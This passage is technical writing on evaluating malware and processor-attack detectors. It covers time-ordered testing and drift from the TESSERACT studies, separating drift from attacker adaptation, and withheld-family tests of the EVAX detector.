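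The evidence shows that evaluators should test crude methods as well as sophisticated ones. A phishing detector that withstands tiny changes to every pixel may still miss a stretched logo. Blind grafting succeeded in the MalSets study, which shows that an attacker can do a lot of damage without any mathematics.

### Training on the future

Even a test with real malware and no simulated attacker can be too easy if it ignores time. Researchers usually split their data at random. In ten-fold cross-validation, for example, they divide it into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. But malware comes in families of closely related programs. If a family first appeared in June 2016, a random split will put some of its members in the training data and others in the test data. A detector deployed in January 2016 could not have trained on any members of that family.

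Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three rules for avoiding this. Every training item must be older than every test item. Within each test period, benign and malicious items must come from the same dates. Otherwise, a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones by the system functions they call. The share of malware in the test data must also match its share in actual use, which they estimated at about 10% for Android apps.

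TESSERACT tested Android malware detectors on 129,728 apps. Under cross-validation, Drebin had an F1 of 91 out of 100, and MaMaDroid, a detector based on which functions call which, had 83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, their scores dropped to 58 and 32.

The third rule matters just as much. When trained on data that was 90% malware, MaMaDroid scored 30 in a time-ordered test with 10% malware and 96 in one with 90%. The 96 is only one point higher than the 95 a detector would score by flagging every app in that test.

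To compare detectors that decline at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time. Let $f(k)$ be a detector's score, such as its F1, in test month $k$ of $N$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUT}(f,N)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(k)+f(k+1)}{2}.$$

This is an average over the months, with the first and last given half the weight of the others. It changed the ranking of the detectors. MaMaDroid had the best published result, partly because its developers had used data that was 86% malware. Over the two test years it came last with 32, while Drebin scored 58 and a neural network using Drebin's features scored 64.

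That ranking didn't last either. In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison between Drebin and the neural network, DeepDrebin, on 259,230 apps. They again trained on apps from 2014 but tested on apps from the following four years.

| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation (F1) | 85 | 84 |
| First year after training (AUT) | 72 | 69 |
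| Second year | 51 | 55 |
| Third year | 39 | 35 |
| Fourth year | 39 | 37 |
| All four years | 50 | 49 |

DeepDrebin was ahead only in the second year. An average over a long period can also hide how far a detector has declined. Drebin scored 50 over four years, but its score was 75 in the first three months and 14 in the last three. The score for the first three months matters most to a defender who retrains every quarter.

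Retraining helped a great deal, but it requires correct labels. Adding every new app to the training data each month raised the four-year scores to 79 for Drebin and 82 for DeepDrebin, but took about 4,200 labels a month. The paper cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 items a day by hand, so each month's apps would take 52 days. Labelling only the 1% of apps that the detector was least sure about would take half a day a month, and it raised the scores to 63 and 65.

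Detectors for other kinds of file declined less. One for Windows programs had an AUT of 80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files had an AUT of 97 over ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android. They also suggest that ten weeks may be too short for much to change.

Time-ordered tests can still leak information from the future through the labels. Both Android studies relied on antivirus verdicts, which Pendlebury and colleagues say take about a year to settle. Their rules cover the dates of the apps but not of the verdicts, so a detector trained at the end of 2014 could learn from labels that nobody would have had until late 2015. Both studies also left out apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged, which are probably among the hardest to classify.

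### Telling drift from a reaction

A falling score over time doesn't show that attackers are reacting to the detector. The malware from 2015 to 2018 came after the detector in these tests, but it wasn't a response to it. Its writers had little reason to study Drebin, a research system, and were more likely trying to get past app stores and commercial antivirus products. Android itself was also changing. Data collection can also lower the score. The Windows detector got worse at the start of 2018, but the makers of that dataset had deliberately included more elusive malware for that year.

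Pierazzi and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately split their apps at random because they wanted to measure the effect of their attack alone. They argued that with a time-ordered split, they could not have told whether the detector was failing because of the attack or because malware had evolved. A random split also made the attack harder, since a detector tends to be most confident about malware that resembles its training data.

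An evaluator who wants to know about both can run the test four ways. The detection rates in this example are invented.

| | Original malware | Malware altered to evade the detector |
|---|---|---|
| From the training period | 90% | 40% |
| From a year later | 70% | 35% |

The detection rate falls by 55 points. Counting drift first attributes 20 points to drift and 35 to the attack, while counting the attack first attributes 50 to the attack and 5 to drift. Neither division is more correct. The two effects overlap, because an attacker gains nothing by disguising malware that the detector would have missed anyway. Reporting all four rates avoids having to choose an order. The MalSets study combined the two effects by altering malware from later months while the detectors kept retraining.

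The defender of a live service doesn't know which items attackers have altered. The defender could train two detectors on the same data, put one into service and let the other score the same traffic without blocking anything. Ordinary drift should affect both, but attackers can react only to the one that blocks them. If the active detector's performance declines faster, the attackers' reaction probably explains the difference. The difference will usually understate the effect of that reaction, because attacks designed for one detector often work on similar ones, as the attacks on Magika did. The defender would also need to find out the true class of some items that both detectors passed, for instance by investigating a random sample.

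### Withholding a whole family of attacks

Another way to test a detector against future attacks is to remove every example of one kind of attack from its training data and see whether it still recognises that kind. Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues (2022) did this with *EVAX*, a detector for attacks on the processor itself. Such attacks read secrets or corrupt memory by exploiting the shortcuts that processors take to save time. Protections against these attacks can slow a computer considerably, so EVAX is designed to switch the protections on only when it detects an attack. It reads 145 counters of activity inside the processor and has to flag an attack before any data leak out.

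The researchers tested EVAX in a simulated processor, withholding one attack at a time and retraining the detector on the others. EVAX caught several of the withheld attacks between 95% and 99% of the time. It caught Medusa 98% of the time, compared with 38% for an earlier detector, PerSpectron. But three others, MicroScope, Leaky Buddies and SMotherSpectre, leaked data before EVAX detected them. Once the researchers added examples of these three to the training data, EVAX caught each of them at least 99% of the time.

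Such a test is easier when attacks related to the withheld one remain in the training data. Medusa is a variant of an older attack called Meltdown, so a detector that has learned to recognise Meltdown is more likely to detect Medusa. The researchers also used the same 145 counters in every round, so the withheld attacks may have influenced the choice of counters.

A withheld attack is new to the detector, but its author has never seen the detector. In the notation used earlier, the test replaces the distribution of bad items, $f_b$, with another fixed one. An attacker who adapts produces $f_b^{T(h)}$, which depends on the classifier $h$. Even without inventing anything, an attacker who can try several kinds of attack will keep the one that works best. If the detector catches a share $d_i$ of attacks from family $i$, the average over $m$ withheld families overstates its performance against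 that attacker:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m d_i\ \ge\ \min_i d_i.$$

An attacker who tried all the withheld attacks on EVAX would choose one of the three it missed, however well it did on the rest.

Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues also tested EVAX on 1.2 million samples from automated tools that generate variants of processor attacks. The area under its ROC curve was 0.985, compared with 0.797 for PerSpectron. These tools vary the attack code without regard to the features a detector uses, so they don't adapt to EVAX. The researchers also made 29 attacks by hand to evade PerSpectron. Attacks designed to evade an old detector favour the new one in any comparison.

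The researchers argue that an attack adapted to evade EVAX would no longer work. A processor attack has only a brief moment to leak data, and they expect any change large enough to fool the detector to make the attack miss that moment. This would be a strong defence, because attackers need their attacks to work. However, the artificial examples used to train EVAX against evasion are lists of counter values that no actual program produced. To test the argument, someone would have to modify working attacks to evade EVAX and check whether they still leaked data.
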